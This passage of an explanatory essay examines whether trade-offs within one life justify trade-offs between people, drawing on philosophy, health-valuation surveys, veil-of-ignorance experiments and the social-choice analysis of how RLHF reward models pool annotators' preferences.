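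Chappell's example is less helpful in Lee's case. Five equal harms may be five times as bad as one, but Lee's loss is larger than either Jo's gain or Kim's, and the example doesn't show that the two gains together outweigh it. His distinction does suggest that a machine should report each flatmate's gain or loss, not only the net figure.

### Addition within one life

So far both sides have mostly assumed that gains and losses can be added up within a single life. Larry Temkin disputed this in *Aggregation within Lives* (2009). Suppose one very long life includes two years of torture, and an equally long life includes no torture but a few extra mosquito bites every month. If each bite is slightly bad and we simply add up the harms, the bites must be worse than the torture once the lives are long enough. Temkin finds this deeply implausible, and almost no one would choose the torture.

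The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart raised a similar case about pleasure in the 1920s. He imagined a creature like an oyster, with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. If it lived long enough, its total pleasure would exceed that of any human life. McTaggart accepted that its life would then be better, but most people wouldn't trade places with it.

If Temkin is right, the focus on separate persons has led critics to misdiagnose some of their own examples. Parfit compares a hell in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one in which a billion people each suffer one minute. The first contains 1,500 years of agony and the second about 1,900, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. Inequality can't explain this, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. Parfit's explanation is that each of the fifteen people is far worse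 off, so their suffering has more weight. Another possible explanation, suggested by Temkin's work, is that very small harms don't add up to a very large one, whether they fall on one person or on a billion.

This makes the analogy between Ana and the flatmates closer in one way. A machine that adds up wants could wrongly let many trivial conveniences outweigh something terrible, whether the wants are all Ana's or come from a large population. In both cases, the mistake would come from adding up the wants.

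A case from Frances Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993) shows a remaining difference between balancing one person's wants and balancing many people's. We can save either one person's life or another's, and if we save the second we can also cure a third person's sore throat. If we added up the benefits, the sore throat would decide whom we save. Kamm thinks it is irrelevant, and that the first person shouldn't lose an equal chance of survival because of somebody else's sore throat. She doesn't reject all addition, since she thinks we should generally save the larger number of lives.

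Suppose that all the benefits are Ana's. She has one of two fatal diseases, each equally likely, and can take only one of two drugs. Each drug cures a different one of the diseases, but the second would also cure her sore throat. She should obviously take the second, because it gives her the same chance of survival and a small extra benefit. The sore throat rightly breaks the tie here, but if Kamm is right, it shouldn't break a tie between different people. Temkin's mosquito bites are therefore a problem for addition both within one life and between people, while Kamm's sore throat is a problem only when the loss falls on someone other than the person whose throat is cured.

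### How much the objection defeats

Because persons are separate, the fact that a trade-off is right for one person doesn't show that a similar trade-off between people is right. It may be right for Ana to accept a worse commute in return for quiet, because she gets the quiet. That doesn't justify a machine in worsening Lee's commute to give Kim quiet, because Lee doesn't get the quiet. This holds however many people the machine is choosing for, and however accurately it has measured what they want.

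Whether the objection also rules out adding up gains and losses across people depends on further judgements. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, separates two claims that critics tend to treat as one. The first is that harms to different people don't add up to a worse outcome. The second is that such sums don't settle what we ought to do. Someone may think that five deaths are worse than one and still think it wrong to kill one person to save the five. Neither claim follows from the fact that people are separate, so a critic has to argue for each. A utilitarian who relies on Harsanyi's premises or Chappell's argument, rather than on a comparison with one person's choices, does not make the mistake Rawls identifies.

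Otsuka and Voorhoeve's cases provide an argument against the sum. Anyone who thinks that the stranger may gamble for one patient's sake, but must help the worse off in a group, can't accept a theory based only on total welfare or a prioritarian theory based only on outcomes. But this conclusion is only as secure as those two judgements. People who would protect the single patient from the worst outcome, as Porter would, needn't give up prioritarianism, though they must still reject the simple sum.

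An objection to every kind of aggregation would need a much stronger premise. Steuwer, in *One by one*, takes separateness to require considering each person's point of view separately, and is sceptical of aggregation. A strict version of this approach would compare Lee's 8 points with each of the other flatmates' losses in turn, so Lee would win even if a thousand people each stood to lose 7 points. Few critics of utilitarianism go that far. Otsuka himself argues in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off…* (2018) that the overall goodness of a distribution matters as well as its justifiability to each individual. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, concludes that separateness raises the question of how to aggregate without answering it.

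Sometimes the flatmates could avoid the question. Suppose they all also care about money, and can transfer points to one another by dividing the rent unequally. Moving from C to B gives Jo 5 points and Kim 4. If Jo gave Lee 4.5 points and Kim gave Lee 3.5, the scores in B would be 2.5 for Jo, 6.5 for Kim and 9 for Lee. Jo and Kim would each be half a point better off than in C, and Lee would be no worse off. B's higher total makes this arrangement possible, but a machine that chose B without arranging the payment would leave Lee with a score of 1.

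## Whether people trade off alike for themselves and for others

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case relies on readers agreeing that a stranger may gamble for one patient's sake but should help the worse off in a group. Surveys and experiments can test whether people make this distinction when they choose. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where governments have tried to set priorities for whole populations by asking individuals how bad various illnesses would be.

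### Trading years and trading people

The *time trade-off* measures how much of a life someone would give up to be healthy. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes a version in which people choose between life A, initially ten years in full health, and life B, ten years with a particular health problem. The interviewer varies the length of life A until the person has no preference, then divides that length by ten to score the health problem on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Researchers still use the method, for example in *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* (2026), a study of a genetic skin disease.

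The *person trade-off* compares benefits to groups of people. Nord (1995), in *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*, describes it as a way of asking people how many outcomes of one kind have the same social value as a given number of another kind. For example, how many people would we have to save from paraplegia to do as much good as saving 100 people from death?

An example from Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, shows how the two answers would agree if one person's exchange rate carried over to groups. Suppose Ana thinks that 50 years with paraplegia would be exactly as good as 40 years in full health. Paraplegia then scores 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, which has two implications for groups of people who would otherwise live equally long:

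- Saving 125 people who have paraplegia does as much good as saving 100 people who don't, because 125 × 0.8 = 100.
- Preventing 500 cases of paraplegia does as much good as saving 100 lives, because each case prevented is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and 500 × 0.2 = 100.

Health economists call a year in full health a *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. Ana values a year with paraplegia at 0.8 of a QALY. A planner who funds whatever produces the most QALYs for the money assumes that exchange rates within one person's life also hold between people.

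### Oregon's list

Oregon tried something like this for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes how a commission ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. Surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, which can both be fatal if untreated, ranked about the same as capping teeth. The commission found this so counterintuitive that it never sent the list to the state legislature.

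Nord, Richardson and Macarounas-Kirchmann (1992), in *Social evaluation of health care versus personal evaluation of health states*, blame the scores that went into the list. Oregon used a version of a scale on which people had rated how undesirable it would be to spend one day in various conditions. The standard version gives a headache a score of 0.756, so relieving about four people of headaches counts as much as saving one life, although the people who rated the headache hadn't agreed to any such exchange.

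In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), Peter Ubel and colleagues tested whether people would accept the implications of their own scores. They had economics students score three health conditions. Some students marked a point on a line, some made time trade-offs, and some took a *standard gamble*, which measures the risk of death a person would accept for the chance of a cure. The researchers then asked each student to choose between treating different groups of patients, with the numbers set so that the student should have been indifferent according to their own scores.

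The students were far from indifferent, and their choices implied that treating severely ill people was between 10 and 100,000 times more valuable than their scores had predicted. All three scoring methods gave too little weight to saving lives and treating the severely ill.

However, the students' choices about groups also contradicted each other. A treatment that seemed ten times more beneficial than another in one scenario could seem a hundred times more beneficial in another. This tenfold inconsistency is as large as the smallest gap, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence. A factor of 100,000 is much harder to explain as inconsistency, though it may reflect a refusal to trade rather than a considered exchange rate.

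### Nord's parliamentarians

Erik Nord had found a similar pattern in Norway. He asked people to rate health conditions from 0 (worst imaginable) to 100 (best imaginable), then say how many cures of a milder condition would equal one cure of a severe condition. If the severe condition scores 15 and the milder one 50, curing the severe condition gains 85 points and curing the milder one gains 50, so the answer should be 85 ÷ 50 = 1.7. The table gives the median answers of groups of 36 to 39 people.

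| Score of severe condition | Score of milder condition | Predicted number of milder cures | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 15 | 50 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 15 | 75 | 3.4 | 100 |
| 15 | 85 | 5.7 | more than 10,000 |

For the 1992 paper, Nord and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were members of parliament choosing between two equally expensive medical units. One would save ten people a year from death and restore them to full health. The other would cure people with a chronic illness, and respondents said how many cures would make it equally valuable. One illness caused anxiety and pain severe enough to prevent work and leisure, but not walking. Personal ratings of this illness implied that 1.5 cures were worth one life. The median answers were 3 cures per life in Norway and 2.6 in Australia.

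Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Of the 115 Australians who considered this illness, 27% thought ten cures were as good as saving ten lives, while 11% wanted at least 1,000 cures. One Norwegian result was also absurd, because the median respondent wanted more cures when the patients had the same symptoms and also needed a crutch, even though this made their condition worse. Little more than a quarter of the people who received the questionnaire in each country returned a usable answer.

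### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

Respondents in Nord's comparison switch from thinking about one person to thinking about many, but they also switch from marking a scale to naming a number of patients. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) gives reasons to distrust the scale. In one survey, people rated a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which caused mild pain once a month, at 92 out of 100. Taken literally, this makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death. But hardly anyone would accept an 8% risk of death to get rid of it, so the rating is a poor guide even to trade-offs within one life.

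The form of the question may also explain why one older index came close to Nord's results. Its designers asked respondents how many times more ill one patient was than another, and told them that their answers would guide spending. The index gives the painful illness a score of 0.70, while the person trade-offs imply 0.67 in Norway and 0.62 in Australia. Nord and colleagues suggest that mentioning spending made people think about society. But Baron and colleagues found that people judge the milder of two conditions to be less serious when asked how many times worse the other is than when they use a rating scale, even if nobody has mentioned spending.

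Distorted rating scales can't explain all of Ubel's results, because time trade-offs and gambles also failed to match people's answers about groups. Another possibility is that people don't pay enough attention to differences in size. Baron and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, to compare kinds of blindness and deafness. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be about a seventh as bad as total blindness, and total blindness about a sixth as bad as being both blind and deaf. Blindness in one eye should therefore have been about 1/42 as bad as being both blind and deaf, but they put it at about 1/9. The same inconsistency appeared when they made the comparisons by trading off numbers of patients, so it probably doesn't come from ideas about fairness. This inconsistency makes any exact exchange rate doubtful, but it pulls answers closer together, whereas Ubel's and Nord's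 respondents gave more extreme answers about groups than their scores implied.

Baron and Ubel propose another explanation for Oregon's failure. When people choose between options, they tend to focus on whatever seems most important, but they consider the other features more carefully when they have to supply a number. In one study, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. Yet when similar people had to say how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as attractive as the cheaper one, they usually said more than 100.

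To see whether this affected priority lists, Baron and Ubel had 70 people rate 16 treatments while seeing their costs, then showed each person a ranking based on those ratings. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up. The effect is real but small, with correlations of only about 0.1. Some people will therefore object to a list like Oregon's even if it matches their own judgements about costs and benefits.

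### The same people, with their reasons

Damschroder and colleagues did not use rating scales. They interviewed 64 members of the American public, who made a time trade-off and then a person trade-off while thinking aloud. The time trade-off concerned two imaginary friends, so greater generosity to oneself couldn't explain a difference between the answers. The table compares the median person trade-off with the median predicted from the time trade-offs.

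| Choice | People | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people with paraplegia must we save to equal saving 100 without it? | 22 | 130 | 100 |
| How many cases of paraplegia must we prevent to equal saving 100 lives? | 22 | 176 | 135 |
| How many cures of moderate leg pain equal 100 cures of severe breathlessness? | 20 | 323 | 650 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, but it is large. When choosing whose lives to save, 91% of participants gave equal weight to people with and without paraplegia, but only 25% of the time trade-offs implied equal weight. One woman explained that her first answer was about what the illness would be like for her, and said of the two groups of patients, "as people, I value them equally". In this group of participants, 68% mentioned considerations such as equality or avoiding prejudice during the person trade-off, compared with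 5% during the time trade-off.

It makes sense that these considerations appear only in the person trade-off. If Ana ranks other people's lives the way she ranks her own possible lives, people with paraplegia can object that she treats them as less worth saving.

In the other two groups, hardly anyone gave reasons of this kind, and the study found no clear gap. With about 20 people in each group and very widely spread answers, it could easily have missed one. For about a quarter of those who compared leg pain with breathlessness, no number of leg pain cures outweighed 100 cures of breathlessness. One participant imagined leg pain in six billion people and still wanted to cure the breathless first. When people traded off time within one life, about a quarter of the answers were just as extreme. They preferred living less than a day with leg pain to living 50 years with breathlessness. The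 refusals to trade between people may therefore not reflect indifference to numbers, since people sometimes refuse to trade within a life too, as Temkin's example of torture and mosquito bites would lead us to expect.

### Gambling, choosing behind a veil and judging from outside

Experiments with money allow a closer comparison, because the same numbers can describe one person's gamble or several people's incomes. For example, Ana could choose between flats B and C for Jo, Kim and Lee, as an outside judge. She could choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, knowing that she will become one of the three but not which. Or she could choose between two gambles for herself, one with equal chances of scoring 7, 10 or 1 and the other with equal chances of scoring 2, 6 or 9.

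Harsanyi proposed that we imagine living other people's lives, and he used the choice we would make behind the veil as a guide to what an impartial judge should choose. If people chose behind the veil as they gamble for themselves, a machine could learn how to divide things among a group by watching how one person takes risks.

Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004), in *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, put eight choices between two firms to first-year business students in Belgium. The jobs paid €500, €1,500 or €2,500. Some students judged which firm would be better for 100 new graduates, some imagined being one of the 100, and some considered only their own chances of getting each job. In one of the choices, firm X had 25 jobs at €1,500 and 75 at €2,500, while firm Y had 5 at €500 and 95 at €2,500. Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality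 aversion*, gives the results:

| Point of view | Students | Prefer X | Prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 93 | 61% | 37% |
| Behind the veil | 92 | 38% | 57% |
| Own risk only | 94 | 28% | 69% |

Firm Y pays €150 more on average but carries a small risk of a very low income. Most students would take that risk for themselves, but most judges wouldn't impose that income on five people. Choices made behind the veil of ignorance were in between.

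The judges weren't always more cautious, though. In another choice, one firm had 20 jobs at €500 and 80 at €1,500, and the other had 36 at €500 and 64 at €2,500. 61% of the judges preferred the riskier firm, compared with only 45% of those considering their own risk. So a machine couldn't correct for the difference just by making its model of a person's attitude to risk more cautious.

Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review this study along with many later ones. Only 10% to 13% of the Belgian students chose in line with expected utility theory, which Harsanyi assumes a rational person behind the veil would follow. They also report that in a survey of 300 people in Barcelona, which compared person trade-offs with health choices behind a veil, people who judged from outside put more weight on preventing deaths. Schokkaert and Tarroux consider the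 difference between judges and people behind the veil quite robust, although students in Israel were an exception in one study.

The difference is less clear when real money is at stake. According to the review, Traub and colleagues found in 2005 that people tended to reject maximin and favoured the highest average income that left everyone above a minimum. In 2009, Traub and colleagues had students in Hannover rank 12 ways of distributing income among five people, with about 60 students in each version of the experiment. Students ranked a distribution above a less equal one with the same total in 58% of cases behind the veil and 62% as judges. In both conditions, the two most popular distributions were those with the highest minimum income. The rankings in the two conditions were much closer than the answers to Bosmans and Schokkaert's most divided question.

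### Is the veil just a gamble?

Someone behind the veil may share money equally out of concern for others or out of fear of ending up poor. To separate these motives, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch let 167 students in Mannheim move points from a lucky position, which started with 12, to an unlucky one, which started with none. Half of whatever they moved was lost. Behind the veil, where the positions belonged to two people and students didn't know which they would occupy, they moved 3.5 points on average. When both positions were possible outcomes for the student alone, they moved 3.1. 44% of students moved the same amount in both cases, and 35% moved more behind the veil. Only 14% moved the 8 points needed to make the worse-off person as well off as possible, which would leave both people with 4.

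Fear of being unlucky therefore explains most of the sharing behind the veil, but probably not all of it. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?* applies the same design to losses and again finds more equal choices behind the veil. But Frignani and Ponti found no significant difference among 192 students in Alicante.

An experiment by Heufer and colleagues in Xiamen may explain the mixed results. Each of 92 students made 40 choices behind the veil and 40 about their own risk. The average share they gave up was 27% to 28% in both. But 24 students favoured the poorer position more than their own attitude to risk would predict, 17 favoured it less, and 51 showed no clear difference. A machine that inferred views about sharing from attitudes to risk would therefore be right on average but wrong about 41 of the 92 students.

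Outside judges also care about things that don't arise when one person gambles alone. Rohde and Rohde asked 55 students in Rotterdam to rank ways of paying ten other people. In one, five randomly chosen people got the larger of two amounts and the rest got the smaller. In another, student numbers determined who got which amount. The final distribution was the same, but the judges clearly preferred the random draw. This fits Diamond's view that people can have a claim to a fair chance.

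### From judgements to morals

None of these results proves that trade-offs between people are morally different. Respondents may be mistaken about groups, about themselves, or about both. Another of Damschroder's participants said that choosing between the two groups made her feel like a bad person, and someone could treat lives equally just to avoid that feeling. Even if people made trade-offs for themselves and for others in exactly the same way, that wouldn't show that it is right to extend the method from one person to many, because they might not notice that somebody else bears the loss.

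The evidence is mixed on which judgements survive reflection. Nord and colleagues (1995), in *Who cares about cost?*, found that most respondents opposed making cost a major factor in setting priorities, even after learning how this view would affect the number of people treated and their own chance of treatment. In two small studies that Schokkaert and Tarroux review, people became less averse to health inequalities between rich and poor after seeing what their choices implied or watching a video of the arguments, but they remained strongly averse.

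Even so, a machine that learned only from the choices people make for themselves would miss these judgements. It would infer from Ana's willingness to give up 10 years in 50 that saving 125 people with paraplegia is only as good as saving 100 people without it. She might reject this immediately, but the machine couldn't learn that from her choices about her own life.

The machine could also ask her about groups, but it couldn't treat her answers as simple exchange rates. *When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) gives the conditions under which the usual calculation makes sense. One condition, which Harsanyi's argument about the coin tosses also depends on, is that only each person's own chances matter.

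The method also requires that improvements add up regardless of who receives them. Suppose one patient is in poor health and another is in fair health. Raising the first to fair and the second to good would have to be as valuable as raising the first to good and leaving the second at fair. Many people would disagree, if only because the first plan helps both patients. Doctor and colleagues tested the requirements in an experiment and found only limited support for the method.

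## How AI systems combine many people's judgements, and who decides

Companies that train chatbots usually show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and pool the replies, rather than asking for exchange rates. Researchers designed this kind of training with a single judge in mind, but developers now almost always apply it to a crowd. It is probably the most widely used single-person method to have been extended to many people. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula at the centre of such training acts as a rule for combining preferences, whether or not its designers intended it to.

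### From comparisons to rewards

Developers call the method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The standard version has four steps:

1. A language model writes two outputs in response to the same prompt.
2. A person, known as an annotator, picks the better one.
3. From many such judgements, developers fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every output a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

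The third step relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two rewards into the chance that an annotator prefers one output to the other:

chance that x beats y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of x − reward of y

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If there are only two outputs and two thirds of annotators prefer one of them, the best fit makes its reward about 0.69 higher than the other's.

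The fourth step can magnify a majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives the ideal result of the adjustment: each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(strength × reward), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Developers choose the strength. Suppose the model originally produced x and y equally often. With a strength of 1, it will now produce x two thirds of the time, which matches the annotators. With a strength of 5, the odds become 32 to 1, so it will produce x 97% of the time, even though a third of annotators preferred y.

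### What the reward measures

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all annotators share one set of rewards and depart from it only by chance. If they really disagree, the fitted rewards still measure each output's *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 18th century proposed a voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that RLHF follows this rule. Given unlimited judgements and a reward model that can give any output any score, the rewards rank outputs in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

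*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the key equation back to work on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and gives a short proof:

1. When the rewards fit as well as possible, no small change to one output's reward can improve the fit.
2. This can only be true if, for each output, the average win rate that the formula predicts against a random rival equals the actual rate, which is the Borda score. If the prediction were too low, raising the output's reward would improve the fit.
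3. An output's predicted win rate goes up whenever its reward goes up. The calculation is the same for every output, because they all face the same pool of rivals.
4. So one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

A Borda winner tends to be an output that most people find acceptable compared with most alternatives. This can be a sensible compromise, though critics complain that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

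### Three firm flatmates or one undecided tenant

Suppose the outputs are recommendations of flat A, B or C, and the annotators are Jo, Kim and Lee, who always pick the flat they prefer. Jo and Lee choose A over B, Jo and Kim choose B over C, and Kim and Lee choose C over A. Each flat therefore wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third of its comparisons with the other. All three have a Borda score of 50%, so they get the same reward. The reward model predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair splits two to one, and the fourth step leaves the language model's recommendations unchanged.

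Now suppose Ana is the only annotator, and each day she can think about only one of her wants. If she thinks about cost, quiet and commute equally often, she too will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three. Her judgements produce the same data as the flatmates' and the same three equal rewards. A developer can replace Ana with Jo, Kim and Lee without changing the calculation or noticing that there is now a conflict between people.

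Treating the variation as noise is defensible for Ana, who might settle on one flat if she thought about all her wants at once. It is harder to defend for Jo, Kim and Lee, who have already thought about everything that matters to them. Asking each person the same question twice could distinguish the two cases. The flatmates would always repeat their answers, whereas Ana would repeat hers only five times in nine. But this requires a record of who gave each answer, and the standard method pools the answers anonymously.

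Siththaranjan and colleagues cover both cases with the term *hidden context*, which means anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. They prove that some hidden context is harmless. Roughly, if it shifts the value of each output at random, independently and to the same degree for all outputs, the rewards still rank outputs by their average value. This describes one person's careless mistakes fairly well but describes disagreement poorly, because some outputs divide people much more than others.

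The rewards also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the pool contains a second recommendation of flat A, and annotators split evenly between the two versions. Both versions still have a Borda score of 50%, but C rises to 56% and B falls to 44%, because annotators usually prefer C to A and A to B. C now has the highest reward although nobody's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives an output less weight the more near-duplicates it has. If each version of A counts half, the flats tie again. To use this correction, somebody must first decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

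In one respect, RLHF may treat minorities better than the Borda theorem suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled judgements has the same average effect on everyone as picking one annotator at random for each question and following that annotator's answer. The main assumptions are that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If each annotator always answers the same question the same way, nobody can gain by misreporting under this random draw, whereas people can gain by misreporting when the option with the highest Borda score always wins. Whether RLHF works more like the random draw or the Borda vote seems to depend on how strongly developers push the model towards high rewards.

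### What comparisons leave out

Adding the flatmates' scores puts B first, with 18 points. The reward model can't capture this advantage because it counts Lee's choice of C over B the same as Kim's choice of B over C, although Lee has 8 points at stake and Kim has 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this could do harm. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. RLHF therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students but much worse for those who need the money.

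Suppose that when the grants are mentioned, 80% of students lose 1 point each and the poorer 20% gain 10 each. The average student gains 1.2 points, but four out of five judgements go against mentioning the grants. If the poorer students gained only 1 point each, the judgements would be the same, but the average student would lose 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method working from pooled comparisons like these can always rank outputs by their average value, however many judgements it has. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. Cederborg's Bob, who wants only one outcome, is an example of what could go wrong.

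They tested the theory on simulated data in which the hidden context could represent two equally large groups of people. Both groups agree on the value of every output worth less than 0.8. Above that level, one group values each output at twice its average value and the other values it at zero. An output with an average value of 0.9 then has a Borda score of only 0.5, while one that everybody values at 0.7 has a score of 0.8. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, so the output with the higher average value got the lower reward.

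People's choices reveal more when they sometimes waver. Suppose Jo, Kim and Lee each choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own scores from the flat table as rewards. Lee scores B 8 points below C, and so almost never picks B over C. B is only 3 points below A, so Lee picks B over A about one time in twenty. When we pool everyone's choices, B has a Borda score of 51.2%, C has 50.3% and A has 48.6%. This is the same order we get by adding up the flatmates' scores, because their occasional lapses reveal something about how strongly they feel.

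As preferences get stronger, people's choices soon stop changing much. A person who prefers one option by 4 points picks it 98% of the time, so a 10-point preference can add less than 2 percentage points to that. Suppose one person prefers x to y by 10 points, and two others prefer y to x by 1.1 points each. Their pooled judgements split almost evenly, as they would if all three were indifferent, although x is ahead by 7.8 points in total.

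Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users choose between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula with sensitivity β. The higher β is, the more often users pick the output they like better. When β is 5, a user who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

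If each user makes only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable. When β is 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. The lowest achievable distortion is about β ÷ 2 when β is large, so the guarantee gets worse as users become more decisive and reveal less about how much they care. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β, and its known upper limit grows with the square of β. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and there may be no guarantee at all if developers choose the pairs of outputs badly.

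These figures describe worst cases and don't estimate how much utility actual chatbots lose. Gölz and colleagues also assume that utilities between 0 and 1 can be compared between people. Someone who rejects such comparisons will find average utility meaningless.

A rival method called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible distortion, even with the penalty. It skips the reward model and sets up a game between two versions of the language model, in which a version wins by producing the output that people prefer. Training aims for a version that no opponent can beat more than half the time. With the flats, this version recommends A, B and C a third of the time each, because a version that favoured one flat would lose to an opponent that favoured the flat that beats it. The average total is then 16.3 points, compared with 18 for B. Nash learning reaches an equal mix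 because it takes account of the cycle in the flatmates' preferences, which the reward model reduces to a three-way tie. It still can't identify B as the best flat, because B's higher total can't be inferred from the comparisons.

Actual reward models also can't score every output independently. They calculate rewards from features of the text, so raising one output's reward changes many others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains how this can violate the Pareto condition. In the simplest case to analyse, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and one set of weights has to fit all the judgements at once. The weights that fit best overall may then rank one output above another that every annotator prefers. A reward model could in principle rank the fourth flat, which scored 6, 9 and 0, above B, although Jo, Kim and Lee all prefer B. Complete agreement is rare,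 so this failure may not arise often. But it means the Borda theorem's guarantees don't automatically apply to the systems developers build.

### Finding out who disagrees

Some researchers have recently tried to detect disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of values for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on a well-known set of judgements in which some annotators had looked for the more helpful answer and others for the more harmless one. When the model learned from only one kind of judgement, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When it learned from both kinds together, the figure fell to 53%. The method detected a conflict that wasn't labelled in the data. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the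 experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect disagreement between annotators like Jo and Kim, who simply want different things.

Collecting more information from each person also helps, because a single comparison from each annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to determine what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then apply any rule they liked, including one that favours the worst off. Other researchers have asked people to pick the best of three outputs, or measured how long they take to answer, which may reveal how strongly they feel.

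Sometimes an AI system doesn't need to combine people's preferences. A chatbot could tell only poorer students about Pell Grants, provided it knows who they are. Researchers have developed methods that learn a separate reward for each group, or that adapt a shared reward to an individual from a few of that person's choices. Tailoring answers this way removes much of the conflict when an answer affects only the person who reads it, though it may also repeat people's existing opinions back to them. It wouldn't help when people have to share one outcome, such as three flatmates choosing a flat.

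### Combining plans and limiting harm

If developers learn each person's reward function separately, they still have to combine the functions without a common scale. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) look for rules that give the same result even if we double one person's rewards. They apply these rules to *policies*, complete plans for what a machine will do in each situation.

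Alamdari and colleagues' solution is to measure how good a policy is for someone by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. With the flats, the possible policies include every lottery between A, B and C. They prove that each flatmate will always rank some shared lottery, such as an equal chance of each flat, at least as high as 44% of all the lotteries. With more situations and actions the guaranteed share falls, but never below about 37%. A computer can often find a policy that is much better than this for everyone by searching for the highest share that all of them can reach together.

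They tried several rules in a simulation of five warehouses, where an inspector can visit only one at a time and an incident may occur in the others. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse. In another, ten people each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The size of the penalties also varied randomly from person to person. In the table, each person's result ranges from 0 (the worst possible policy for them) to 1 (the best). Inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the typical result is the geometric mean.

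| Rule | Inequality, 5 people | Typical result, 5 people | Inequality, 10 people | Typical result, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Help the worst off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest total Borda score | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest share for everyone | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum did badly because it gave almost no weight to one person. Even the rule that helps the worst off did worse than the two rules that ignore the size of people's numbers, because it can also treat a person with large numbers as if they had a large loss. But the comparison favours the rules that ignore size, since it rescales each person's results from 0 to 1. If someone's penalties were larger because an incident would really hurt them more, ignoring the size would be a mistake. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the machine already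 has an accurate reward function for each person.

Another approach, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keeps the sum but sets a floor under everyone's expected welfare. Suppose the flatmates can use a lottery, and the floor is an expected score of 2. Choosing B outright would leave Lee with 1. A 7/8 chance of B and a 1/8 chance of C gives Lee exactly 2 and the group an expected total of 17.875. The machine could also have reached this solution by giving Lee a weight of 1.125, at which B and C tie. The paper proves that this holds in general, so setting a floor amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it.

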